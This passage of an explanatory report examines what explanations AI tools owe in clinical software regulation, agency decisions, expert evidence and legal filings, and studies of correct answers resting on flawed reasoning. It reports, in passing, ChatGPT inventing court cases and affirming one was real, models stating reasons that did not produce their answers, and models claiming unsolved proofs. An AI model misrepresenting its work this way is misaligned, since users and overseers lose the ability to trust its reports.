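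Those key variables resemble the principal reasons in a credit notice, but a clinician is owed more explanation than a credit applicant. Another example that fails is software that ranks treatments for depression. It clearly identifies its inputs, but it does not provide the full reports of the studies it relies on, identify the ones that best match the patient, or include considerations such as drug warnings.

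### Urgent decisions and what the FDA relaxed

Clinicians who must act immediately do not have time to review an explanation, however good it is, so the FDA does not treat software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as meeting the fourth criterion. Software that detects sepsis or a stroke from a patient's record and raises an alarm is therefore a device.

The agency is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. A clinician may follow wrong advice or fail to act because the software did not prompt them. Urgency makes both errors more likely because it leaves less time to consider other information.

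The law firm Covington describes the 2026 changes as helpful clarifications rather than fundamental deregulation. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA expected software to offer a list of options, even where only one made sense. Under the 2026 changes, it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The guidance does not define "clinically appropriate", though one of its examples accepts a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. If more than one diagnosis were clinically appropriate, the anaemia system would have to list the other possible causes.

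The FDA also moved its objection to urgent uses from the third criterion to the fourth, which makes little practical difference. The 6 January text still mentioned urgency under the third criterion in at least one place, which an article in the National Law Review described as a possible oversight. The FDA corrected the text in the 29 January version by deleting a reference to time-critical decisions.

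Covington also criticises the FDA's guidance for not addressing how AI products, including chatbots for clinicians, can meet the criteria. The guidance mentions machine learning only as one example of a method that a developer might describe. Language models sometimes give medical reasons that did not produce their answers, and the guidance, unlike Regulation B, includes no test of whether the stated basis produced the recommendation.

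### The rule on source attributes

A separate federal rule gave hospitals information about predictive tools in their record software, whether or not those tools were devices. It came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme for electronic health records. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the definition of these tools, which covers algorithms that learn relationships from training data and produce a prediction, classification or recommendation. A typical example is a score for a patient's risk of returning to hospital.

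From January 2025, developers of certified software that supplied such a tool had to disclose 31 "source attributes", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. Developers also had to tell users which uses were out of scope and whether the tool drew on particular demographic data, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The California Attorney General (2026) wrote to the office about its plan to drop the disclosures, and compared them to a nutrition label.

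ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule known as HTI-5, appeared in October and will end the requirement on 28 December 2026. GAO's report to Congress on the rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*, confirms the date. Developers will no longer have to display source attributes, keep them up to date or manage the tools' risks as a condition of certification, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026).

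The law firm Reed Smith reported that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change. In the final rule, the office argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters replied that the disclosures' main readers were the hospital teams who choose, buy and monitor software.

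Both sides could be right about who read the disclosures. Source attributes gave a process-based explanation that was the same for every patient, so a doctor could not use them to judge whether a particular alert was correct. A purchasing committee, however, could learn from them that a developer had never tested its tool on children. The office was right that the disclosures were of little use at the bedside, but that is a weak reason for withholding them from the committee.

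Nonalgorithmic argues that for many tools outside the FDA's device review, only the nondiscrimination rule now remains. This slightly understates what remains, because a developer who wants to stay outside device regulation still has a reason to describe its data and validation under the fourth criterion. But the recommendations to describe them are not binding, and the FDA does not review exempt software before sale. The blog advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again whenever the developer updates the model.

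It also advises hospitals to record how often staff overrule a tool, and cites Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted approval for treatments to show why. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so the clinicians reversed more than half of the cases the AI had not approved. The vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denials, which a buyer would want to know. These were decisions about Medicare coverage, and the figures do not show whether any explanation helped the reviewers.

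### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

The FDA's fourth criterion assumes that a clinician who can review the basis for a recommendation will notice when the recommendation is wrong. Researchers have tested this assumption by deliberately giving clinicians bad advice.

The best-known experiment predates most clinical use of language models. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Some descriptions came with predictions from a reasonably accurate AI model, and others with predictions from models the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one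 that rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to see explanations as well, in the form of heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had most influenced the model. When the model was biased, the map could highlight areas that had no bearing on the diagnosis, which gave an attentive clinician a chance to notice the fault.

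| What the clinicians saw | Change from their 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---:|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 percentage points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 percentage points |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased model, and that difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the study does not rule out a moderate benefit. It does show that clinicians could look at evidence of a model's fault and still follow its advice.

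A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but the clinician has to work out why. A language model can give its reasons in words, which may be easier to check. Spitzer and colleagues tested this idea in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (2025). In their randomised experiment, radiologists made 2,020 assessments of cases with images. Some had no AI support, while others saw a language model's diagnosis alone, with a comparison of alternatives, or with step-by-step reasoning.

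Radiologists were most accurate with the step-by-step version, which raised accuracy by 12.2% compared with no support, 7.2% compared with the diagnosis alone, and 9.7% compared with the list of alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues concluded that the reasoning helped them find and correct the model's errors.

This is the best evidence here for showing intermediate steps. The radiologists could check a written claim about a shadow or a fracture against the image in front of them. The result is weaker evidence for showing steps that the reader cannot check, such as a model's statement that one cause is more common than another. It does not depend on the reasoning being faithful, because a false statement about the image is a useful warning whether or not it produced the diagnosis.

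Another 2025 trial measured how much harm wrong advice from a language model can do. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and access to recommendations from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to check its output. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

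The doctors who received only correct recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some wrong ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The trial was small, used written cases and did not compare explanation formats, so it cannot show which format would have protected the doctors. But the errors lowered their scores even though they had learned to check the model and were free to ignore it.

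Together, the studies only partly support the fourth criterion. Clinicians may not examine the basis for a recommendation even when it is available to them. Explanations seem to help most when they make specific claims that the clinician can compare with evidence already to hand, which supports the FDA's advice to show patient-specific facts and missing values. To find out whether a particular screen works, a developer would have to test it with clinicians and include some deliberately wrong recommendations. The FDA suggests usability testing in some cases, but does not ask developers to include such errors.

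### Proven outcomes in place of explanations

If explanations protect clinicians so unreliably, regulators could ask developers for proof that patients do better instead of explanations. London made this case in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and the mechanism of lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, is still uncertain. Doctors accept such drugs because experience and trials show that they help. *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) similarly argued that current explanation methods could not justify individual decisions and that thorough validation was a better safeguard.

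US device law already tends toward this approach for some software. A program that reads mammograms fails the first criterion for exemption from device regulation, whatever explanation it provides, so its developer has to satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective. For many devices, though, the FDA accepts evidence that the product is similar to one already on sale, which is a lower standard than requiring a trial.

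Mammography also provides the best case for relying on outcomes. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest.

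*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers and colleagues (*The Lancet*, January 2026), reports the full results. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings, which include those the screening missed, were 12% less common with AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. The news service ecancer reported in January 2026 that earlier results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload.

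Few explanation studies offer evidence as strong as this trial, which followed real patients until their next screening was due. The result on cancers diagnosed between screenings matters because a higher detection rate alone could partly reflect cancers that would never have caused harm. The trial did not establish whether fewer women died. The AI did provide some explanation, since a radiologist could look at a marked area and disagree with it.

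The usual reply is that a trial measures average benefit and cannot show whether the recommendation for a particular patient is sound. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of the cancers at screening, but doctors cannot tell from that figure which women's cancers were missed. Doctors also do not know which patients a drug will help, but they can check that the patient has the right condition, is taking the right dose and has no allergy to the drug. They need to see the software's inputs to make the equivalent check on its recommendation. If the anaemia system reads another patient's ferritin result, a doctor cannot detect the mistake from the system's excellent trial record.

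Trial results also apply to a particular product used in a particular way. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but a developer can change a language model every few months. Trials need to test people using the model, not just the model alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public invented medical situations. On their own, the language models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group that used whatever sources they liked. The participants were not clinicians, so the size of the gap may not carry over to hospitals. The Swedish trial is more convincing because it tested radiologists and software together.

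Screening is unusually well suited to proof by trial, because radiologists repeat the same task many thousands of times and the cancers they miss often come to light later. A hospital that asks a language model about anaemia in one patient, drug interactions in another and a rash in a third has no comparable trial for each answer. Even where a good trial exists, it mainly reduces the need to explain the method. The doctor still needs a few lines listing the values the software used, their dates and anything missing.

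## What explanation is owed in courts and legal work

The explanation the law requires depends on who is giving it. A public body must state the reasons it acted on, an expert witness must connect the data to their opinion, and a lawyer must vouch for the authorities cited in a court filing. A government employee dismissed over a computed score may be entitled to enough information to check the calculation.

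### When a public body decides

The Administrative Procedure Act requires US courts to set aside decisions by federal agencies that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983) is a leading US Supreme Court case on what this means for an agency's reasons. The federal road safety agency had required carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts, which close around the passenger without any action. It then dropped the requirement, saying it could no longer be sure that the rule would do much for safety. Carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and owners could detach most of those belts.

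The carmakers' plans were real, but they did not justify the decision. More people might well have worn detachable automatic belts, which work until someone unhooks them, than manual belts, which must be fastened on every trip. The US Supreme Court held that the agency had ignored this difference and had given no basis for declining to require nondetachable belts. The agency had also failed to consider requiring airbags alone.

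In an earlier case, the US Supreme Court had said that an agency must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". Judges look for that connection without asking whether they would have made the same choice, and they accept an unclear explanation if they can reasonably follow the agency's reasoning. An agency therefore doesn't have to set out every step, but it must show how its evidence led to its decision.

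The agency must also have relied on that connection at the time. The US Supreme Court held this in *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp* (1943). Managers of a utility company had bought its shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganise it. The SEC ordered them to give up the shares at cost plus interest, based on principles of fairness that it believed courts had already established. The Court found that those principles did not support the order. Other grounds might have supported it, but the SEC had made no findings on them, so the order could not stand. The Court added that agencies need not justify their decisions "in any particular manner or with artistic refinement".

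The SEC then reconsidered the case, gave new reasons based on the statute it administered, and reached the same result, which the US Supreme Court upheld in 1947. An agency can replace bad reasons by deciding the case again, but its lawyers cannot supply better ones in court. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* notes that an appeal court, by contrast, may uphold a lower court's judgment even if the judge gave the wrong reasons for it.

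English law has no general duty to give reasons, though statutes and fairness often require them. *South Bucks District Council v Porter (No 2)* (2004) is the usual authority on how detailed reasons must be. A planning inspector had allowed a Gypsy woman in poor health to keep her mobile home on protected land, and the council complained that the inspector's reasons were inadequate. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, upheld the permission. Lord Brown said that reasons must let the reader understand why the matter was decided as it was and what the decision-maker concluded on the main disputed issues. They can be brief and need not mention every relevant consideration.

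### Whether a chain of thought could supply the reasons

Language models can easily write out reasons, so an agency might save a model's chain of thought and present it as the reasons for a decision. In *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, Ping sets three conditions for doing this. The reasoning must fit the evidence, the explanation must be detailed enough for someone else to reproduce the result, at least in theory, and the explanation must match the reasoning the model actually followed. Ping derives the last condition from *Chenery*.

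Ping doubts that current methods meet these conditions. A model may favour an answer it already leans towards, or reason towards one answer and switch to another at the end. Writing out the steps reduces invented facts but can make the remaining ones harder to detect, because it raises the model's confidence at each step and some detection methods rely on signs of low confidence. Officials may also defer to a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model reached its answer. Researchers have begun to audit chains of thought on legal questions for this mismatch.

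In a hypothetical case, a model recommends refusing a fishing permit, and an official refuses it, giving the applicant's incomplete catch records as the reason. The applicant sues. The agency asks the model for a fuller explanation and gets three sensible paragraphs about falling fish stocks. Under *Chenery*, the court cannot uphold the refusal based on those paragraphs, even if the state of the stocks would have justified it. If the catch records are in fact complete, the refusal fails and the agency has to decide again.

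The position is less clear if the model composes the paragraphs after reaching its answer but before the agency sends the refusal. An official who checks them against the evidence and adopts them has arguably made them the agency's own grounds, however the model came to write them. Courts don't normally investigate an official's thought process either. On this view, Ping's third condition is stricter than the case law. But an official who accepts the answer and attaches the paragraphs unread has not acted on them, so they are after-the-fact reasons even though they were written before the refusal was sent.

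The Supreme Court has also rejected a reason that an agency gave when it made its decision. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the commerce secretary said that a citizenship question on the census would help enforce voting rights law. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question from early on and had looked for another department to request it. The Court found the stated reason contrived and sent the decision back. Such findings are rare because they need unusually clear evidence, but an agency that uses a language model may create that evidence itself, for example by saving a prompt that reads "write reasons for refusing this application."

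### When an expert or a machine gives evidence

Experts in US courts may give opinions on matters they did not witness, so judges check that the opinion follows from the data. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician who had smoked developed lung cancer and blamed PCBs, toxic chemicals in the fluid he worked with. His experts relied partly on a study in which infant mice developed cancer after massive injections of PCBs. He was an adult with a much smaller exposure, and the mice had a different type of cancer. The experts also cited a study that found more lung cancer deaths than expected among former workers at an Italian factory, but the researchers were unwilling to link the deaths to PCBs.

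The Supreme Court held that the trial judge could exclude the experts' opinions. It said that a court may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion, and need not accept a connection just because the expert asserts it. The experts had disclosed real studies but had not explained how results from heavily dosed infant mice applied to this man.

Suppose a face recognition system reports a 92% match between a suspect and a figure in dark, grainy video, but its developer has tested it only on passport photographs. Even if the system logged every step of its calculation, the log would not show that a 92% match is as reliable on poor video as on passport photographs.

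Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, expert testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of them to the case. Since 2023 the rule's text has stated that the party offering the testimony must show that it more likely than not meets these conditions. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the judicial body that drafts changes to the rules, many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury.

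Rule 702 applies when an expert uses AI to reach an opinion. It does not clearly apply when the output is presented by someone who ran the system without knowing how it works. The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap by applying the Rule 702 conditions to machine output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The committee's example, repeated by the law firm Proskauer, is an AI diagnostic report offered in a malpractice case to show that a doctor missed a diagnosis.

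Rule 707 is not in force. The committee voted 8–1 to publish a draft in May 2025, with the Justice Department dissenting, and took public comments from August 2025 to February 2026. Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but did not advance it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

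The committee scheduled an October symposium to examine, among other things, whether the rule is necessary, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. It met in Boston on 15 October and began with a panel on faked recordings (Brinsa, 2026, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, a lawyer who wants to challenge unaccompanied AI output has to argue from the existing rules.

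The revised draft still shows what federal rule-makers think a court should examine. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Under the accompanying note, judges should consider whether the developer validated the system in conditions similar to those in the case, which is the *Joiner* question. They should also consider whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

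The note also says that when nobody can explain how a system works, the judge should usually find that the party offering its output has not shown the method to be reliable. That party can overcome the problem if an expert describes how the developer trained the system and shows, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. As with medical software that has done well in trials, a low error rate does not show whether the system erred in this case, and the opposing party cannot cross-examine the software to find out. The draft note therefore suggests that the judge warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

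### When a lawyer files work drafted with AI

Courts do not usually require lawyers to disclose how they reached an argument, but lawyers must vouch for it. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis in the law. The English High Court held in *Ayinde* (2025) that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them.

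*Mata v. Avianca* is the best-known case of lawyers failing to do this. A passenger sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart injured his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued after the two-year limit in an international treaty. His lawyers filed a response citing court decisions that appeared to help him, including one in which an airline's bankruptcy paused the time limit. One lawyer had found the decisions with ChatGPT, and a colleague signed the document without looking them up.

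Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find several of the cases the passenger's lawyers had cited, and the judge ordered copies. The passenger's lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had generated, including most of a supposed appeal court opinion called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. The lawyer who did the research had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It answered yes, but this did not verify the case, because ChatGPT had also generated it. A search in an official source would have shown within minutes that the case did not exist.

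On 22 June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. The judge wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper. The court punished the lawyers for abandoning their duty to check the opinions and then standing by them after the court had questioned them. The passenger lost the case because he had sued too late.

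Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of decisions in which a party relied on content invented by AI, usually false citations. It lists ten fabricated authorities in *Mata*. Willison (2025) counted 116 cases in the database in May 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 that December. By 10 October 2026 the total was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the software company Vaquill AI.

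These figures count court decisions, not every filing with invented citations, and many such filings may have gone unnoticed. They include people representing themselves as well as lawyers. Some of the growth must come from judges and opponents checking more carefully. We also can't tell how often AI-drafted filings go wrong without knowing how many there are in total.

A citation tells an auditor exactly where to look, but the auditor still has to confirm that the source exists and supports the point. Suppose the memo in the invented example about an unpaid invoice says that the debtor's signed letter of 2021 did not restart the six-year limit because the debtor disputed the amount owed, and cites an appeal decision for this. A search will show whether the decision exists, but the memo will still be wrong if the decision held that such a letter did restart the limit. The lawyer therefore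 has to read the relevant passage and make sure no later case has overruled the decision.

Both faults can occur in one filing. In *R (Munir) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, which the UK's Upper Tribunal decided in November 2025, Charlotin records one fabricated authority and four that the lawyer's filing misrepresented. The tribunal referred the lawyer to the professional regulator. Someone who checked only whether the five authorities existed would have found the fabrication but missed the four misrepresentations.

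Research tools that search a legal database before they answer should invent fewer cases, but they can still misdescribe a real one. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites an article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. Magesh and colleagues tested products available in 2024 and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or its source did not support it. The rates for current products may be lower, though the library points to a 2026 federal appeals court decision, *United States v. Farris*, as an example of the problem.

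The library also quotes a recent change to one US state's court rules, which requires anyone filing a document to verify that its authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Read narrowly, the rule covers the case name, the reference and perhaps the quotation, so a lawyer could comply while citing a real case for something it did not decide. The general duty to have a proper basis for an argument still covers that fault. A careful firm would record who read each authority and which passage supports the point.

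### When a secret score costs someone a job

In most of these situations, a few accurate reasons and a source to check are enough, but a group of Houston teachers needed much more to contest the scores that put their jobs at risk.

Starting in 2011, the Houston school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, SAS software that compared the growth in their pupils' test scores with the state average. The software divided each teacher's result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and used the quotient to assign one of five ratings. A quotient below −2 earned the lowest rating, "well below" average. If two teachers each had a standard error of 2 points, a result of −4.02 would give −2.01 and the lowest rating, while −3.98 would give −1.99 and the next rating up.

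For several years the score made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract. The teachers' union and several teachers sued, arguing that the district was violating the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars a public employer from taking away a protected job without due process of law. Courts had already held that due process entitles teachers facing dismissal to learn the cause in enough detail to show any error in it.

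The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes how little the teachers could do to check their scores. SAS treated its code as a trade secret and would not show it even to the district, which did not verify the scores or pay anyone else to do so. Teachers received a general description of the method, guidance on reading their reports and a list of the pupils linked to each teacher. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their scores from this information. The union's expert, who had far more access to the code, could not reproduce the scores either.

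Correcting a known mistake was difficult too. The district told teachers that a correction would require paying for a new analysis of every teacher, which might change everyone else's ratings. The court concluded that a teacher could not verify one score without the data behind all of them.

The judge relied on a case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs after drug tests. They had learned how the laboratory worked and had questioned its director, but they could not have their samples retested because the laboratory had destroyed them. An appeal court had found this unfair. By the same reasoning, the Houston teachers needed a chance to test their own scores, and a description of the method was not enough.

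The district replied that the teachers' right to due process did not entitle them to put SAS out of business by making it disclose its trade secrets. The court agreed, but said the remedy was to overturn the policy of using secret scores for such decisions while keeping the trade secrets protected. In C-203/22, the EU's top court instead required the disputed information to go to an authority or court that could weigh both sides' interests.

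The ruling allowed the due process claim to go to trial but did not find that Houston had violated the Constitution. The parties settled in October 2017. The district agreed to stop using the system and pay $237,000 in legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The American Federation of Teachers said this ended dismissals based on such scores in Houston, because no contractor was willing or able to meet the court's standard.

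The ruling came from a trial court, so it does not bind other courts, and the constitutional duty does not apply to private employers. How much the score influences the decision also matters. The opinion mentions *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider a secret risk score when sentencing, provided it did not determine the sentence. Houston also called its score only one factor, but the court did not believe a hearing officer could freely disregard it, given the district's targets for removing teachers with low scores.

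If a school district replaced the scoring software with a language model, giving teachers the model's written reasons would probably not satisfy this standard. A teacher might spot an error in them, such as the wrong class list, but could not confirm from the text how the model had used the test results. The district would have to provide the inputs and a way to repeat the assessment, including the model's version and settings.

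Repeating a calculation shows only whether the employer followed its method correctly. The teachers also argued that the method was unreliable and biased against those who taught certain kinds of classes. The court rejected that claim under a much more lenient test, which lets governments use "blunt tools" if those tools have some rational connection to a legitimate aim. A teacher who could reproduce the score exactly might therefore have had no constitutional remedy even if the score measured teaching poorly.

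## Deciding which steps of the reasoning must be shown

Most of the rules on credit, medicine and legal work let an explanation leave out many of the steps between the input and the conclusion. The main argument for showing some of them is that a right answer can come from bad reasoning, which may give a wrong answer in the next case. Suppose a model always counts the six-year limit for a contract claim from the invoice date, when it should count from the date payment was due. If the invoice is ten years old, the model will rightly conclude that the claim is out of time. If the next client still has a week left to sue, the same mistake could lead them to give up a claim they could have brought.

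An accuracy figure can hide many such mistakes. Suppose a system gives 1,000 yes-or-no answers, and 100 of them rest on flawed reasoning. If half of those 100 are right by luck and the other 900 are all right, the system is 95% accurate. But 50 of its 950 right answers, or 1 in 19, rest on flawed reasoning. A reviewer who checks only the answers will find the 50 wrong ones and miss the flaws behind the 50 lucky ones.

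Flawed reasoning will seldom reach the right answer by luck when the answer is a precise figure, such as a repayment calculated to the penny. A lucky answer is more likely when one of two possible outcomes is much more common. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on recent free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The court had found a violation in 77% of them, so always answering "violation" would have scored 77%. GPT-5.4 scored between 77% and 82%, depending on its instructions.

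Errors also build up over a long chain of reasoning. If an output has twelve steps and each is 98% reliable, all twelve are correct only about 78% of the time (0.98¹² ≈ 0.78), assuming the errors are independent. Some steps have no effect on the conclusion, so the conclusion can be wrong less than 22% of the time. If only four steps affect it, all four are correct about 92% of the time.

### Early evidence of right answers with wrong steps

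Researchers first measured the problem in mathematics, where steps are easy to check. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of training a language model on school-level problems. With outcome feedback, the model learned only from whether its final answers were right. With process feedback, it learned from the steps by imitating people's full solutions. The two models gave wrong final answers about equally often, 23.5% and 22.3% of the time, so a buyer who compared only the answers would have missed a difference in their reasoning. Among solutions with right answers, human readers found a wrong step in 19.8% of those from the outcome-trained model and 11.4% of those from the process-trained model.

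These figures are rough because the readers often disagreed. Uesato and colleagues' best system also used a second model to score solutions. Among its right answers, 3.4% had a wrong step in the reasoning, compared with 14.0% in the best earlier work.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) moved to harder problems. They used about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps to train a model to pick the best of many attempted solutions. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 newer exam questions in science and mathematics, it succeeded 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a model trained only on final answers. The two models were trained on different sets of solutions, but training on step judgements also gave better results in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both methods.

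Both studies were about training, but they matter to auditors because they show that grading the steps provides information that grading only the answers misses. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) gives more recent examples of AI judges whose written reasons got worse when the judges were trained on outcomes alone.

In medicine, *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested an older OpenAI model on 207 image quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model answered 81.6% correctly, against 77.8% for physicians who could not look anything up. Physicians who read its reasoning found flaws behind 35.5% of the correct answers, mostly in its descriptions of the images. Some of these flaws may not have threatened the diagnosis, because the physicians could grade a description "partially correct" if it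 missed minor details.

The gap between correct answers and sound reasoning was widest in mathematical proofs. Leading models already matched top human contestants in competitions that mark only a numerical answer. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, with experts marking the full proofs. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%, and seven of the 11 scored below 5%. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, and one often skipped essential steps by calling them "trivial".

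That result was soon out of date. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites Google's announcement that an advanced version of Gemini reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The gap between answers and reasoning can therefore shrink within months, so an auditor should not assume that an old figure applies to a new model.

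### What newer models get wrong

In medicine, AI systems can still reach the right diagnosis after making unsafe decisions. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, replayed 96 cardiology admissions, giving AI systems only the evidence available at each point and asking for a decision. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable final diagnosis in 91.6% of cases. In 35.2% of those, it had made at least one earlier decision that could have caused the patient moderate or severe harm. Across all the systems, the figure was 55.2%.

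The most common failure was leaving out something urgent. For example, a system might reach the right diagnosis by discharge but omit an anti-clotting drug on the first day. No patient received this care, and the harm ratings are subjective. Ten raters with clinical backgrounds judged the same 50 errors and agreed only slightly more than chance would predict.

Results were better in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), where reviewers looked for biases and process errors in models' written reasoning and found them in 8.8% of 1,008 evaluations. The rate was 1.7% for the best three models and 26.7% for the worst, and no error was serious enough to harm a patient directly.

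The two studies differ partly because Chen and colleagues also rated what the systems should have done and didn't. *PhysicianBench* (2026) fits this explanation. In it, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 seldom reached a wrong clinical conclusion, but they left out details such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. A reader who checks only the steps on the page can easily miss such omissions, so it helps to have the system list what it looked for and did not find.

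The legal evidence is less reassuring. Raina and colleagues had three senior law students mark GPT-5.4 on the four steps the human rights court follows: whether the state interfered with free speech, whether the law allowed it, whether the aim was legitimate, and whether the interference was necessary. The steps were about equally thorough when the model predicted the court's decision correctly (4.27 out of 5) and when it didn't (4.20). The students marked only 22 cases, but in those a reader could infer almost nothing about the reasoning from a correct answer.

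One of the cases concerned printouts sent to a prisoner in Turkey. GPT-5.4 wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" a finding that the interference was unlawful. That finding alone would have meant a violation, but the model went on to the next step without concluding that there was one. A reader who saw only its final prediction could not have noticed the inconsistency.

Models can also reach the right legal answer without citing the right law. In *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026), between 35% and 66% of correct answers on criminal law did not cite the governing authority. The models tested were small or old, such as GPT-4o-mini.

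In an opposite case from finance, described in *RusFinChain* (2026), a solution scored 0.85 out of 1 for its steps but got the final answer wrong because of an arithmetic slip at the end. The answer therefore needs checking even when the steps are good. Under the marking rules in *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025), a test of financial AI, the marker checks the final answer first, gives an overall score of zero if it is wrong, and only then checks the formula, inputs and units in each step. *FinHopper* (2026) instead awards its final-answer mark regardless of the process, so an answer that is right by luck earns that mark in full.

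### Finding the load-bearing steps

*From Small to Large* (2026) gives a simple example of a reasoning step that would change the conclusion if it were different. Two models answered the same medical question equally fluently and at similar length. They differed on one anatomical fact, and that fact determined which answer was right.

*Medical thinking with multiple images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to check models' explanations of radiology cases step by step. The judge rated only 182 of the 1,509 wrong steps it found (12%) as critical to the diagnosis. A reviewer who gave every step equal attention would spend most of their effort on errors that hardly affected the result.

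To find the load-bearing steps in the invented memo about the unpaid invoice, a lawyer can work backwards from its conclusion:

1. Write the conclusion in one sentence. Here it is that the claim is out of time.
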